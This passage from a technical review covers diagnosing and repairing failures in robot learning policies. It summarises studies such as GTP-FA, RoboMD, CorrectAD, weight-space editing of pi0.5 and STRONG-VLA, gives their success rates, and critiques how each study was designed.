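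Choosing the right cases for extra practice also mattered. Extra practice on randomly chosen hard cases gave worse results than sampling all the starting grasps uniformly (the row without extra practice). With targeted practice, behaviour cloning reached 49.6% from 100 demonstrations per task, slightly more than the 46.8% it reached from 200 with uniform sampling. However, the diagnosis itself takes 20,000 runs to test 200 grasps with 100 reruns each, and Xu and colleagues don't claim that the method needs less simulation or computing overall.

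Two of the researchers also labelled 150 failures by hand without seeing the method's labels. The method's labels matched theirs in 92% of cases, counting the three cases they were unsure about as errors. Both had helped design the method's rules, so their labels may contain the same errors. The method has no label for causes other than grasp and planning. If a camera fails, the method must still label the failure as one or the other, which may lead to retraining a part that was working.

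### A real robot with better grasps

On a real Franka arm, GTP-FA raised π0.5's average success over five tasks from 11.2% to 76.8%, with 50 trials per task. Both versions learned from the same 300 demonstrations per task, but they differed in much more than attribution. The original π0.5 found a grasp from the camera images. The new version received a grasp from a separate detector, which a vision-language model had helped to select, and then did the rest of the task.

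One of the objects, an orange, was almost as wide as the gripper could open, so a dedicated grasp detector could have helped a great deal by itself. To isolate the effect of attribution, the team would have had to test the same detector and vision-language model without attribution. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't do this.

The failure counts show how closely the two parts are connected.

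| Outcome in 250 trials | Original π0.5 | With GTP-FA |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28 | 192 |
| Grasp failure | 161 | 19 |
| Planning failure | 48 | 32 |
| Unclear | 13 | 7 |

The number of planning failures fell by only a third, but far more runs got past the grasp. Among runs that either succeeded or failed at planning, the share that failed dropped from 63% to 14%. The policy may have improved, or better grasps may have made its task easier, and the counts fit both explanations.

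### Failures that appear after their cause

GTP-FA only has to choose between two parts, and the grasp always comes first. In longer tasks, the error may occur many steps before anything visibly goes wrong. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined AI agents that write a robot's control program, read a report of how it performed in simulation, and revise the code. The study varied how much detail the report gave about each run.

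| Report | Hanging up a wrench | Packing a syringe | Meshing gears | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of the whole run | 7% | 90% | 10% | 25% |
| Result of every motion | 45% | 55% | 80% | 36% |
| Result of every skill | 90% | 50% | 70% | 52% |

In the wrench task, the agent that saw only the final result kept rewriting the last reaching movement, where the failure was visible. The cause was an earlier wrong estimate of the position of the wrench's ring. Reports on every motion left out steps without movement, such as perception, so they helped less than reports on every skill.

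Besides the timing of the error, it was also helpful that the skill reports gave positions relative to the objects and marked important parts, such as the ring. When the reports gave positions in the room's coordinates and left out the marked parts, success on the wrench task fell to 25%, although an agent could have calculated the relative positions itself.

When the task was packing a syringe, however, agents did best with the simplest report. The final scene already shows a syringe lying across the opening of its container, and a more detailed diagnosis can apparently distract agents from an obvious one.

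Even with good information, some agents improved much more than others. In a separate comparison with the same kind of feedback, Claude Opus 5 at its highest effort setting improved from 45% to 74% in two rounds of revision, while GPT-6 Astra went from 43% to 48%. The agents also tended to patch their programs instead of redesigning them. When a syringe hit its container, they usually raised the arm by a fixed distance or added retries. The human-written program explicitly represented the syringe and the obstacles and planned a path around the obstacles, which should also work when the layout changes.

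*ReTrace* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a robot successfully grasps, lifts and turns a plug, but its grip could cause a collision when it inserts the plug. The system looks for such earlier causes and limits how much it changes between attempts so it can determine whether each correction helped.

### Learning from planted faults

A system can also learn to find causes from failures whose causes are known. *Recover, Don't Just Continue* used its single-factor failures to train a model to predict whether a step succeeded, why it failed and what to do next. On new planted faults, the model was correct about whether a step succeeded about 80% of the time, but it identified the right cause only 58% of the time in navigation and 55% in manipulation. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model without this training, identified the right cause 40% of the time in navigation and 43% in manipulation.

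Knowing the cause seems to help. When the researchers told three untrained models only that a task had failed, the models improved little. When they also gave the cause, the models' success rates rose from 22% to 28%, 20% to 27% and 20% to 24%.

The trained model gives the robot's policy new instructions without changing the policy itself, which is useful when nobody can retrain it. On a real arm, this raised π0.5's success rate from 45% to 62% over 100 trials. But the model also divides tasks into shorter steps and lets the robot try again, and either of these could help without a correct diagnosis. In simulation, π0.5 did better on tasks with several steps but worse on simple ones, possibly because of the new wording.

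Wrong judgements did harm here too. The team trained π0.5 with an extra reward based on a model's judgement of each completed step. Average success fell from 74.8% to 71.0% with judgements from an untrained model, but rose to 76.0% with judgements from the trained model.

The training data contains only failures that the robot can recover from and whose causes are visible in its observations. A slowly drifting sensor would probably not qualify, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of performance on hidden faults.

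### Repairs that target conditions instead of parts

An engineer can sometimes repair a policy without knowing which part of it is responsible for a failure. *RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) trains a search procedure to find the conditions in which a robot arm fails, such as a red table or dim light. The procedure learns from labelled successes and failures which conditions resemble one another, then uses those similarities to search for likely failures without running the robot each time.

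The team then fine-tuned a cube-lifting policy on the worst conditions. Its score rose from 67.9% to 92.8%, compared with 85.5% after fine-tuning on a larger set of failures (9.0 GB of data instead of 1.3 GB). The paper describes the larger set in one place as all known failures and in another as randomly selected ones, so it isn't clear which of these the targeted set outperformed. If a red table causes failures, the policy may be misjudging the cube's position, or it may be locating the cube correctly but choosing a bad movement. Training on red tables could fix either problem.

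*CorrectAD* applies a similar idea to end-to-end driving systems such as UniAD. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a vision-language model explain each predicted collision and describe what training data would help, then had a video generator produce matching scenes. They tested the explanation and the generator separately.

| Extra training data for UniAD | Average collision rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31% |
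| Random copies of existing scenes | 0.35% |
| Generated scenes, no diagnosis | 0.31% |
| Diagnosis, no generated scenes | 0.29% |
| Generated scenes that match the diagnosis | 0.19% |

Generated scenes reduced collisions only when the diagnosis guided them, which is good evidence that the diagnosis improved the repair. But the explanations can be wrong about the mechanism. For one rainy scene, both the model's explanation and the human experts' reference answer mentioned a slippery road. Tyre grip can't have caused the collision, because no car drives the planned path in this test, and a collision means only that the path comes too close to another road user. The explanation may still have been useful because it led to more training scenes with rain.

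### Whether the weakness has moved

A repair can raise the success rate and still break behavior that worked before. Coelho and Solowjow (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models*, checked for such damage by running the old and new versions of π0.5 on the same scenes. An AI agent had diagnosed a recurring failure in each task, then edited about 6,000 of the model's 3.35 billion parameters to add a small corrective movement.

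| Task | Success before | Success after | Scenes fixed | Scenes newly broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer | 56.5% | 70.5% | 41 | 13 |
| Press a bell | 87.3% | 96.7% | 29 | 1 |
| Put objects in a basket | 67.7% | 84.4% | 121 | 37 |

In the hammer and basket tasks, the edited robot failed in about one in nine of the scenes it had previously handled. The overall success rate would not have shown this. Some outcomes may also change by chance, and an engineer could measure how many by running the old version twice.

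Random edits of the same size had no consistent effect. Reversing the bell edit to move the gripper up instead of down increased hovering failures from 4 to 19 in 100 scenes, so the corrective movement produced the gain. But the part that produces actions may not have been at fault, since a corrected movement can also make up for a misjudged position. Edits for two other tasks, putting a can in a pot and turning a switch, brought no significant improvement.

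In the basket task, failures at the basket rose from 12 to 19 after the repair, but more objects also reached it. If the runs that reached the basket are those that succeeded or failed there, the failure rate at this stage rose only from 3.4% to 4.3%. That difference could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that the weakness moved to a later stage. GTP-FA's real-robot results need the same care, because planning's share of the classified failures rose from 23% before the repair to 63% afterwards even though the number of planning failures fell.

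Re-testing should also include disturbances that the repair did not target. Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, trained VLA models first on disturbed instructions, then on disturbed images, and finally on clean data. They used this order for every model, without first diagnosing which input was weakest. The table shows OpenVLA's average success.

| Type of disturbance | Original | Before the final clean stage | Full training |
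|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, seen in training | 47.1% | 60.3% | 68.1% |
| Instructions, new | 44.9% | 51.3% | 55.8% |
| Images, seen in training | 47.0% | 45.0% | 51.3% |
| Images, new | 68.6% | 64.8% | 68.6% |

Before the final stage, the model had improved with disturbed instructions but worsened with disturbed images. The clean data reversed this loss on average, but with one kind of changing image noise, success was still 6 points lower than before the repair.

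The strength of the disturbance also matters. In a separate comparison with Gaussian image noise, OpenVLA originally succeeded 0.8% of the time. Xie and colleagues' training raised this to only 1.0%, while RobustVLA's training raised it to 60.9%. A test with milder noise, where the model succeeded 65% of the time, would not have revealed this weakness.

Fixed tests can also miss weaknesses that only a new search would find, such as those the second adversary found in Shi and colleagues' blind walking robot.
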